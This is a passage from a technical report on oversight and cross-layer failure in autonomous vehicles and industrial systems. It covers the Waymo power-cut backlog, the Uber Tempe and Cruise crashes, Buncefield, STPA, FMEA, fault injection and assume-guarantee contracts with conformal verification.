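Published figures on staffing are scarce. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, reports that Goldman Sachs estimates six vehicles per remote worker at present, rising to 26 by 2035. The Goldman Sachs figure may count everyone employed rather than only those on duty. Staffing one position around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so 70 assistants on duty implies about 300 employees, or one for every ten vehicles.

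The workload can't be calculated from either ratio alone, because it also depends on how often cars ask for help. All seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey how often this happens, though Waymo wrote that most requests resolve themselves before an assistant answers. Shifts also vary, lasting 12 hours at Aurora and seven and three-quarter hours at May Mobility, which gives a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

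### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request an assistant's confirmation before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog.

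Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that some signals were dark by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

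The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted each stop as a separate car.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how driverless cars affected emergency services during the power cut. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, averaging five minutes each, and spent most of that time on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power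 cut. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response.

The assistants' task was mostly easy, because the cars reported the problem themselves and a dark traffic light is simple to recognise. Oversight failed because one shared cause led many cars to send requests for help at the same time, and the answers came too late. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

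Firefighters blocked by a driverless car could see the problem and knew what to do about it, but they couldn't simply drive the car away. According to SFMTA, they first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to them, so they can't take over without reaching someone at the company.

A hypothetical fleet illustrates how abruptly remote assistance can fail. Its 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, each answer takes 30 s, and ten assistants are on duty. Together, the assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under 2 s.

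Suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every 15 minutes of driving. The assistants still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It drives for 15 of those minutes and stands still for the other 25, so about 500 cars are stationary at any moment.

A company can prevent this by reducing the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests, and it has added an alert for surges in requests. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and puts fewer cars on the road if necessary. Adding assistants also helps, but a company that hires enough of them for the busiest hour of the year pays most of them to sit idle at other times.

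Where the cars wait also matters. Wong describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 during which cars run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over by themselves. An assistant spent several hours checking the cars and calling passengers, but the cars were already out of traffic. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants handle each car separately.

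California has since tightened its rules. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local officials can also electronically order driverless cars out of an area. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

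### Alarm floods

Plant operators usually have more time to act than drivers, but they may have hundreds of readings to watch. An alarm is meant to direct their attention to a problem that needs a response, but one failed part can set off many alarms. If a cooling pump stops, for instance, the operator may get alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature, then others from every unit the pump cools.

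Under the industry standard ISA-18.2, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The standard recommends that floods take up less than about 1% of the time.

In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 s. This is equivalent to about 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that rate, and an important one is easy to miss.

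Learned fault detectors can make this worse. Suppose a plant installs 500 of them and each gives one false alarm a day. The operator then gets about 3.5 false alarms every ten minutes, which is more than the standard considers manageable. If the detectors find one real fault a month, only one alarm in 15,000 is real, and the operator has good reason to stop checking them. Engineers can group alarms that share a cause or suppress those that follow from another alarm, but they have to do this carefully, since a suppressed alarm may be the one that reveals a second fault.

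### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

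Together, these articles touch on all five conditions, but they set no detection rate, response time or staffing level. A control room with a stop button and trained staff could appear to comply even if its alarms arrive too fast to read. The assessment therefore depends largely on what evidence the assessor requires to show that staff can oversee the system "effectively".

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts, the date is 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates that apply depend on that amendment. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which are covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law.

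### Evidence that oversight works

Simulator trials can measure whether people notice a problem, understand it and respond in time. The event has to come as a surprise, so each participant provides only one fully realistic trial. If all 32 participants respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9% (the 95% upper bound from the 3/n rule). To gather more data, an operator can insert test events into ordinary work. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage and counting how many the screeners find.

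Workload studies examine whether people have attention to spare. One common method is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Another is to give people a small extra task, such as responding to a light, and measure how much their responses slow as the main task becomes harder. These studies should cover quiet periods as well as busy ones, since Mackworth's observers missed signals when they had almost nothing to do.

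Staffing models use the kind of calculation shown above for the invented fleet. They need records of how often cars request help and how long answers take, and they must include events that affect many cars at once. A model that treats requests as independent would have predicted short waits in San Francisco. Outsiders can't currently check these models because the companies keep request rates confidential.

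Drills test the whole arrangement, including the telephone lines. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans in proportion to fleet size, and to have companies test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it takes a live drill to measure how long the call goes unanswered while hundreds of cars are also sending requests for help. The drill also has to be large enough to overload the staff, because Waymo's confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts.

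## How failures pass from one layer to the next

In the San Francisco power cut, a backlog of requests to remote assistants led to cars blocking emergency vehicles. Surve and colleagues point out that harm may appear in a different layer from the one that contains the weakness. To trace such a failure, engineers have to look at what each layer passes to the next.

### What crosses a boundary

The layers mostly pass data to one another, and this data can go wrong in four ways. In the braking example, the car travels at 15 m/s, the person is 30 m ahead and the margin is 3.75 m.

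- A value can be wrong. If sensing reports 36 m, the control layer starts braking 6 m too late.
- A value can be late. A correct distance that arrives 0.3 s late is 4.5 m too long by the time the controller uses it.
- A value can be missing, and the controller then has to fill the gap somehow. If it holds the last distance for half a second, the error grows to 7.5 m. If it treats "no detection" as "empty road", it won't brake at all.
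- A statement of uncertainty can get lost. Suppose sensing estimates 30 m, give or take 4 m, but passes on only "30 m". The person may be 26 m away, slightly less than the 26.25 m the car needs to stop, and the controller has no way to find out.

Lost uncertainty is probably the hardest of these to find in a log, because every number in it may have been the best estimate available.

Bulusu adds a case in which the data are correct and on time but the receiving layer uses an outdated model of the machine. If a drone picks up a heavier load and its firmware keeps the control settings for the lighter one, the drone can become unstable even if every sensor works correctly. Checking the data at the boundary would not reveal the mismatch.

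### Four patterns

Feedback can amplify a small error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone is 1 m too high and that at each step its controller corrects 1.2 times the measured error. If eₙ is the error at step n, then

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − 1.2eₙ,

so the error goes from 1 m to −0.2 m to 0.04 m and soon disappears. If each measurement arrives one step late, the controller corrects the previous error instead:

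eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − 1.2eₙ₋₁.

Although only the delay has changed, the drone now swings to 1.4 m too low, then 1.9 m too high, then 2.6 m too low, and the swings keep growing. An attacker can also exploit the loop. In the RockDrone attack that Bulusu describes, a single tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and give false readings of rotation. These readings distort the estimate of the drone's state, and the controller destabilises the drone by correcting for a rotation that isn't happening.

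A later layer can also mask an error in an earlier one. Suppose the guard described earlier fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations, and a software update makes the planner create such a situation every 100 hours instead of every 10,000. Collisions become a hundred times as frequent, yet a 10,000-hour test still has a 90% chance of containing none. The same test would contain about 100 interventions by the guard instead of one, so engineers could detect the change by counting interventions. Stopping errors from spreading is a proper aim of design, and Bloomfield and Rushby list "fault containment regions" among the purposes of a system's architecture. But if the system doesn't record the errors it contains, engineers can miss a fault like this one.

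Common-cause failures can affect several layers that share, for example, a clock, a power supply or a map. Bulusu notes that clock drift can misalign sensors and controllers and lead subsystems to make incompatible decisions. In the braking illustration, an undetected offset of 0.25 s between the camera and controller clocks uses up the whole margin. A guard that relies on the same timestamps would accept the old distance as current.

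A recovery action can do harm if it relies on wrong information. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Recovery actions are especially prone to this problem because they begin when something has already gone wrong, and the fault may lie in the sensing that guides them.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB report, radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s), and no sensor or system reported a failure.

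| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
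| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it had no history from which to work out the pedestrian's movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted, the software assigned a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along the lane. Neither prediction suited a person walking across the road. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. The position it passed on was roughly right, but her movement was missing. The changing classifications were also a sign that the system couldn't identify the object, but they did not make the car slow down.

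The failure reached the control layer 1.2 s before impact, when the software first recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of applying maximum braking.

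The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before impact and looked up about 1 s before it. She began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She had been looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and Uber rarely reviewed the recordings that would have revealed this. Uber had also recently removed the second operator from its test cars.

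Without the one-second hold, braking could have begun 1.2 s before impact, but the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. Stopping from 20 m/s within those limits takes about 42 m, so the software needed a correct prediction about 2.1 s before impact, which was 3.5 s after it first detected her.

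The software might have made that prediction if it had kept her earlier positions each time it changed her label. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than 4 s before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about software that had changed in many ways. Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough by itself, because at 3.9 s and again at 2.5 s before impact, the software had a short history of her movement and still predicted that she would travel along the lane.

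Better evidence supports leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking on. Uber's design switched it off whenever the company's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The emergency braking would therefore probably have saved her, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the stated limit of the pedestrian function, when braking would have begun.

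The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the vigilance research described earlier suggests that operators cannot be relied on to pay constant attention.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The record of the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct. Cruise paid for both, and parts of the technical report are blacked out. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

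A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph and carried her along for 1.7 s before she fell towards the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 s before it struck her, and Exponent calculated that this was the last moment a brake command could have prevented contact. The car began to brake 0.25 s before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

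The car's software detected the collision but got its location wrong. It inferred which side had been hit from tracking data recorded just before the impact, when the lidars could detect only the woman's raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact.

The control layer would have triggered an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a valid place to stop. After standing still for less than 0.1 s, the car set off again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph.

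Several sensors picked up signs that something was wrong. The left-hand camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected but did not track them. Her body resisted the car's motion enough to trigger the traction control. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive said the car could otherwise have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block.

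According to Exponent, the car's software got the woman's location wrong. Its intermittent classification of her made no difference to the pull-over, because after a collision the software responds to every object that isn't a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. A better classifier would therefore not have prevented the pull-over. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) are less precise in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, where they write that the car's perception software "misclassified the situation".

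Remote staff had about 7 s between the car setting off again and its final stop. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote assistant saw the woman thrown onto the car and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts because neither person gave it an interview. Even if they are accurate, 7 s is very little time to understand an unfamiliar scene over a video link and stop a manoeuvre already under way.

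Information still arrived late or went missing after the crash. The full video was ready at 2.14 am, but the company's system did not notify staff until all the other data had uploaded, at 6.28 am. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, and posted this at 3.45 am. Communications staff still told reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. In meetings with regulators, employees played the video or tried to, sometimes over a poor connection, and did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to mislead, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

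One rule would almost certainly have prevented the dragging: after hitting anything that may be a person, the car stays where it is until someone has checked. We can be this confident because the car had already detected the collision and stopped. The rule does not require better perception or faster remote staff. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions, and reported that the new software would have kept the car stationary in this case. The rule would not have prevented the first impact, and it creates another hazard, because a stationary car may be standing in fast traffic or on a railway crossing. Correcting the map might also have kept the car still, but that would have helped only at places with the same mapping error.

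### The fuel tank at Buncefield

Public records of robot accidents are usually much less detailed. Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 humanoid robot that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment, but the only cause they can give is a reported malfunction. Some older industrial accidents are far better documented, including the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005, which British regulators described in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011).

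At about 3 am, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. The operators' display kept showing the old level, and the tank's high-level alarms could not sound because they took their readings from the same gauge. A separate switch should have shut off the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to overflow at about 5.37 am. The vapour exploded at 6.01 am, and 43 people were injured.

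The faulty gauge showed the operators a plausible reading instead of no reading. Fitting the padlock would very probably have stopped the failure from spreading, since the switch did not depend on the gauge. Software could also have detected the fault by comparing the inflow with the level, because the level in a filling tank cannot stay the same for two and a half hours. That check would have given the operators ample warning, but they would still have had to act on it. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months without anyone resolving the problem.

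### Searching for chains in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component is broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Next, they identify when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe command.

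Take a driverless car's command to pull over after a collision. One loss is injury to a person, and a corresponding hazard is that the car moves while somebody is in contact with it. The driving software sends the command to the steering, motor and brakes, and gets feedback from cameras, lidar and wheel sensors. Remote assistants are a further controller above the software. STPA asks about four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

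| How the command goes wrong | Example for "pull over" |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The car stays in fast traffic and another vehicle hits it |
| The software gives it | The car moves while a person is underneath |
| The timing or order is wrong | The car moves before the software has located the person it hit |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car stops across two lanes, or drives on with damaged steering |

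Analysts ask what could cause the unsafe control action "The software commands a pull-over while a person is underneath". In sensing, the person may be too close to the car for the lidar to detect. In computation, the software may infer the point of impact from a track that it lost just before the collision. In control, the rule may treat "no person detected" as "no person there", or the map may wrongly indicate that the car hasn't reached a suitable place to stop. In human oversight, the picture may reach the assistant after the car has started to move.

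The analysts then turn the unsafe action into a requirement, such as "After a collision, the car must not move until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or touching it." This requirement covers all of these scenarios, including versions the analysts didn't think of. It also conflicts with the first row of the table, since the car may be stopped in fast traffic while it waits for evidence. Designers have to resolve that conflict before the car is on the road.

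Such an analysis is easy to write after the crash, but beforehand STPA could not have guaranteed that somebody thought of a person under the car, even though it would have made Cruise's engineers ask when a pull-over is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even the most effective hazard analysis methods can be imperfect and depend on the analysts' skill and experience. STPA also gives no probabilities. Feng and colleagues associate it mainly with the physical and system-software layers of their scheme, though the method is not restricted to them.

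### Failure modes and injected faults

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from individual components. Analysts list how each component can fail and trace the effects on the rest of the system. In many versions, they score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to set priorities. The product is a crude guide because it can rank a dangerous failure and a minor one equally. A frozen camera image might score 10 for severity, 3 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection, which gives 60. A fault with scores of 2, 6 and 5 also gets 60, although it could never seriously hurt anyone.

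FMEA is well suited to broken parts, and a worksheet for Buncefield would almost certainly have included a stuck gauge. In the Cruise crash no part had broken, so a list of hardware failures would have had no entry for it. A worksheet that covers functions could include "wrong point of impact" and "wrong lane edge in the map", but analysts usually consider one failure at a time, and the dragging required both errors together. A wrong lane edge alone looks harmless, since it would only make a car move a little further before stopping.

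Testers can use fault injection to check such chains, corrupting data at the boundary between two components and observing what the whole machine does. The bit-flip tests described earlier instead measured the effect on a network's output. In the braking illustration, adding 2 m to the measured distance uses 2 m of the 3.75 m margin, and delaying the brakes by 0.15 s uses 2.25 m. Neither fault causes a collision alone, but together they exceed the margin by 0.5 m, and the car hits the person at about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h).

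The number of fault combinations grows quickly. A car with 20 internal connections, each of which can carry a wrong, late or missing value, has 60 single faults and 1,770 pairs. Each pair can occur in thousands of traffic situations and start at any moment. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used a learned model in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* to choose faults and situations likely to cause an accident in two industrial driving systems. Their tool found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. This count is not a failure rate, because the tool deliberately looked for the worst cases. Simulators can also reveal only what they represent. For example, a simulator that removes pedestrians after an impact could not have shown the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian.

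A few studies have compared FMEA and STPA directly. In a controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), 21 students analysed three safety-critical systems using STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to combinations of failures. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward-collision avoidance system and got broadly similar results, though FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors.

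These differences fit how the two methods work and are a reason to use both. However, the studies are small, and they count the hazards or requirements that analysts wrote down, so a long list may still omit the chain of failures that later causes a death. A stronger test would give analysts the design documents of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and check which method led them to the failures that caused it.

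## Contracts between layers and end-to-end guarantees

The car in the braking illustration can pass a separate test of each layer and still hit the person. Suppose one team finds that the distance estimates are wrong by up to 2 m. With the planned reaction time of 0.5 s, the car needs 26.25 m to stop, or 28.25 m with an allowance for the error. The person is 30 m ahead, so the sensing passes. Another team finds that the reaction can take 0.7 s. With a perfect distance estimate, the car would then need

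15 × 0.7 + 18.75 = 29.25 m,

so the computation passes too. If the long delay and the 2 m error happen together, the car needs 31.25 m and hits the person at about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h).

Each team treated the whole 3.75 m margin as its own. For a perception error of e metres and a reaction time of t seconds, the car stops in time if

e + 15t + 18.75 ≤ 30.

Every extra 0.1 s of delay therefore reduces the allowable sensing error by 1.5 m. Limiting sensing error to 2 m and delay to 0.6 s brings the total to 29.75 m, so the claim holds again. Limits of 0.5 m and 0.7 s give the same total, so the engineers can choose whichever pair is cheaper to achieve. Either pair works only up to the planned speed. At 16 m/s, the first pair would require 32.9 m.

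*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls the general problem "cross-layer non-compositionality". Individually verified parts fail to form a trustworthy system because their assumptions, interfaces or constraints don't match.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that certain assumptions hold. The car's engineers could write these three:

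| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Clear daylight, speed of at most 15 m/s | Distance error of at most 2 m |
| Computation | A new picture every 0.1 s, only approved programs on the chip | Reaction within 0.6 s |
| Control | Dry road, distance error of at most 2 m, reaction within 0.6 s | Speed of at most 15 m/s, and a stop before reaching a person who appears at an estimated 30 m |

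*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets. An engineer can use a chip's datasheet to design a circuit without knowing the chip's internal layout. Similarly, the stopping calculation holds for any camera, program or brake that meets its contract.

In the formal definition, a behaviour is a complete record of one possible drive, including the weather, true distances, estimates and timings. A contract is a pair of sets of behaviours (A, G). A contains the behaviours in which the assumptions hold, and G those in which the guarantee holds. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. Outside A, the component may do anything. If A excludes fog, for example, the sensing team has still met its contract when the distance estimate is wrong by 20 m in fog.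 Theorists therefore usually add all behaviours outside A to G, which makes the contract "saturated".

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. If a new computer is guaranteed to react within 0.5 s under the same assumptions, its contract refines the one in the table, so engineers can install the computer without repeating the stopping calculation.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule for composing saturated contracts:

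G = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ …

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ …) ∪ (all behaviours outside G),

where ∩ keeps what the sets have in common and ∪ joins them. The whole system guarantees everything that its components guarantee. Its assumptions can be weaker than theirs, because behaviours outside G never occur if every component meets its contract. In the table, control assumes a distance error of at most 2 m. In clear daylight at up to 15 m/s, a larger error would break the sensing contract, so nobody has to assume separately that it won't happen. In fog the sensing contract allows any error, so clear daylight remains an assumption of the whole car.

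The speed limit is harder to handle, because the two contracts depend on each other. Sensing guarantees small errors only if the speed is at most 15 m/s, and control guarantees that speed only if the errors are small. A car that drives at 20 m/s with a 5 m error breaks neither contract, since both sets of assumptions have failed. The composition rule alone can't exclude this case, but engineers can exclude it by putting the guarantees in time order. Suppose the car starts below 15 m/s, sensing is accurate whenever the current speed is within the limit, and control keeps the next speed within the limit whenever the errors so far have been small. Then neither contract can be the first to fail.

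Engineers can also work out what a missing component has to guarantee, an operation that *Pacti* (2023) describes under the name "quotient". If the 2 m error and the braking are already settled, the reaction time may be at most

(30 − 2 − 18.75)/15 ≈ 0.617 s.

### How the probabilities add

Learned components rarely meet a contract every time. Suppose the distance error exceeds 2 m in 5% of decisions and the reaction time exceeds 0.6 s in 1%. The probability of at least one failure is at most 6%, however the failures are related. It is 5.95% if they are independent, and 5% if the reaction is late only when the distance error is also too large. The car therefore stops in time in at least 94% of cases, provided that the other assumptions hold. The real figure may be higher, because the car can still stop in time with a distance error of 2.1 m if the reaction takes only 0.5 s.

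This sum soon becomes useless over many decisions, as it did for a guard whose error bound held only at each moment. The true risk may be far lower, since all the failures could fall within a few foggy trips, but nobody can claim a lower figure without knowing how the failures are related.

Limiting the total risk by making each decision safer requires a lot of data. An hour of driving contains 36,000 decisions, so a total risk of 5% allows each decision a risk of one in 720,000. The conformal rule described under sensing would need at least 719,999 measured errors to give a bound at that level.

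### From error bounds to a guarantee for a whole run

Waite and colleagues avoid this sum because each of their regional error bounds, described under sensing, covers a whole run. Together the bounds form a contract between sensing and control that may fail in at most 5% of runs. To turn this contract into a guarantee about the machine's motion, they first replace the camera and its network with the true value plus an unknown error, which avoids having to model images mathematically. They then use reachability analysis to calculate every state the machine could reach at each step if all errors stay within their bounds.

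At most 5% of runs contain an error that exceeds its bound, and a run can leave the calculated states only after such an error. If the calculated states include no collision, at least 95% of runs are therefore free of collisions. This holds even if the errors within a run depend on one another, because the 5% limit applies to whole runs.

Region size matters because a loose bound enlarges the reachable sets. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries by repeatedly combining and altering candidate divisions and keeping the best. It gives most weight to states that the machine visits often and early, because early errors have the longest time to grow. On the first test problem, the largest reachable set was 0.203 with seven regions of equal size and 0.115 with seven regions chosen by the algorithm.

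*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by dividing the states along two dimensions instead of one and letting the regions' shares of the 5% differ. It also merges similar branches of the reachability calculation, which splits whenever a set of states crosses a region boundary or could trigger different commands.

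Their first test was Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem mentioned under sensing. A network estimated the car's position from images that the researchers had blurred, although its training images varied only in contrast. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner in a corridor. A network and a filter estimated its heading and position from 21 lidar readings, and the controller steered fully left or fully right. For each problem they recorded 4,000 runs, which for the racing car also appear to be simulated, and kept 2,000 of them for testing. They compared their bounds with an earlier method whose error bounds vary with time instead of state:

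| | Mountain Car, by state | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Smallest verified distance to a wall | – | – | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Computing time | 256 h | 48 h | 213 h | 196 h |

On Mountain Car, dividing by state made the reachable sets about 21% smaller but took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than the earlier method's. The gain in the first paper looked bigger partly because Waite and colleagues had tuned the earlier method on only 100 runs, which gave a largest reachable set of 0.225, against 0.115 for their own method. When Geng and colleagues tuned the earlier method on 200 runs, its largest set fell to 0.177. On the racing car, total size differed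 by only 0.5%, although the new method verified a slightly greater distance from the wall.

The racing-car result covers five seconds of driving. Allowing fewer branches cut the calculation from 213 hours to 49, but it also reduced the verified distance to the wall to 9 cm. The calculation is done before the car drives, so the time is tolerable for one corner and one controller, but it would be a serious obstacle for city driving.

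The guarantee also depends on the equations of motion being exact, but those for the racing car leave out wheel slip, which caused much of the trouble with the delivery robot described in the section on control. New runs must start in the same way as the recorded ones and use the same controller, so a software update that changes the steering requires a new set of recorded runs. Waite and colleagues gave the Mountain Car controller the true speed, and they left the move from simulation to real machines for future work.

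A 95% guarantee is also far from what a road vehicle needs. To lower the risk to one in a million per run with nine equally treated regions, engineers would need at least nine million recorded runs. Still, the result is end-to-end because it joins a learned sensing component, whose errors engineers can only measure, to a proof about motion, and the final percentage has a precise meaning.

### A contract for pedestrian detection

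*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts to specify learned perception modules, although many people doubt that contracts can cover perception because nobody can fully specify "sees pedestrians correctly". The paper agrees that learned modules lack specifications, and adds that unit tests and modular design need them as much as proofs do. A perception contract lists, for each true state, the outputs that the module may give. The module's real outputs must stay within the list over a stated range of environments, and the control loop must remain safe for every output on the list.

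Engineers can therefore derive a requirement, such as the 2 m limit for the braking car, from what control needs, without describing a person's appearance, such as their coat or posture. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) built such contracts from data for an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. The contracts give testable conditions for a safe touchdown or passage. The researchers also found that a low sun could break the contracts.

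This works well for locating things, but a distance limit doesn't cover people the detector misses. For them, engineers could add a contract such as "In clear daylight, the detector misses at most one in 100,000 people within 40 m." They would first have to decide whether a child in a pushchair or a passenger behind a bus window counts. Then, by the 3/n rule, they would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss to support the contract. The objection is right that no contract captures everything people mean by seeing correctly, but a narrower contract is still useful if the safety argument needs only the narrower property.

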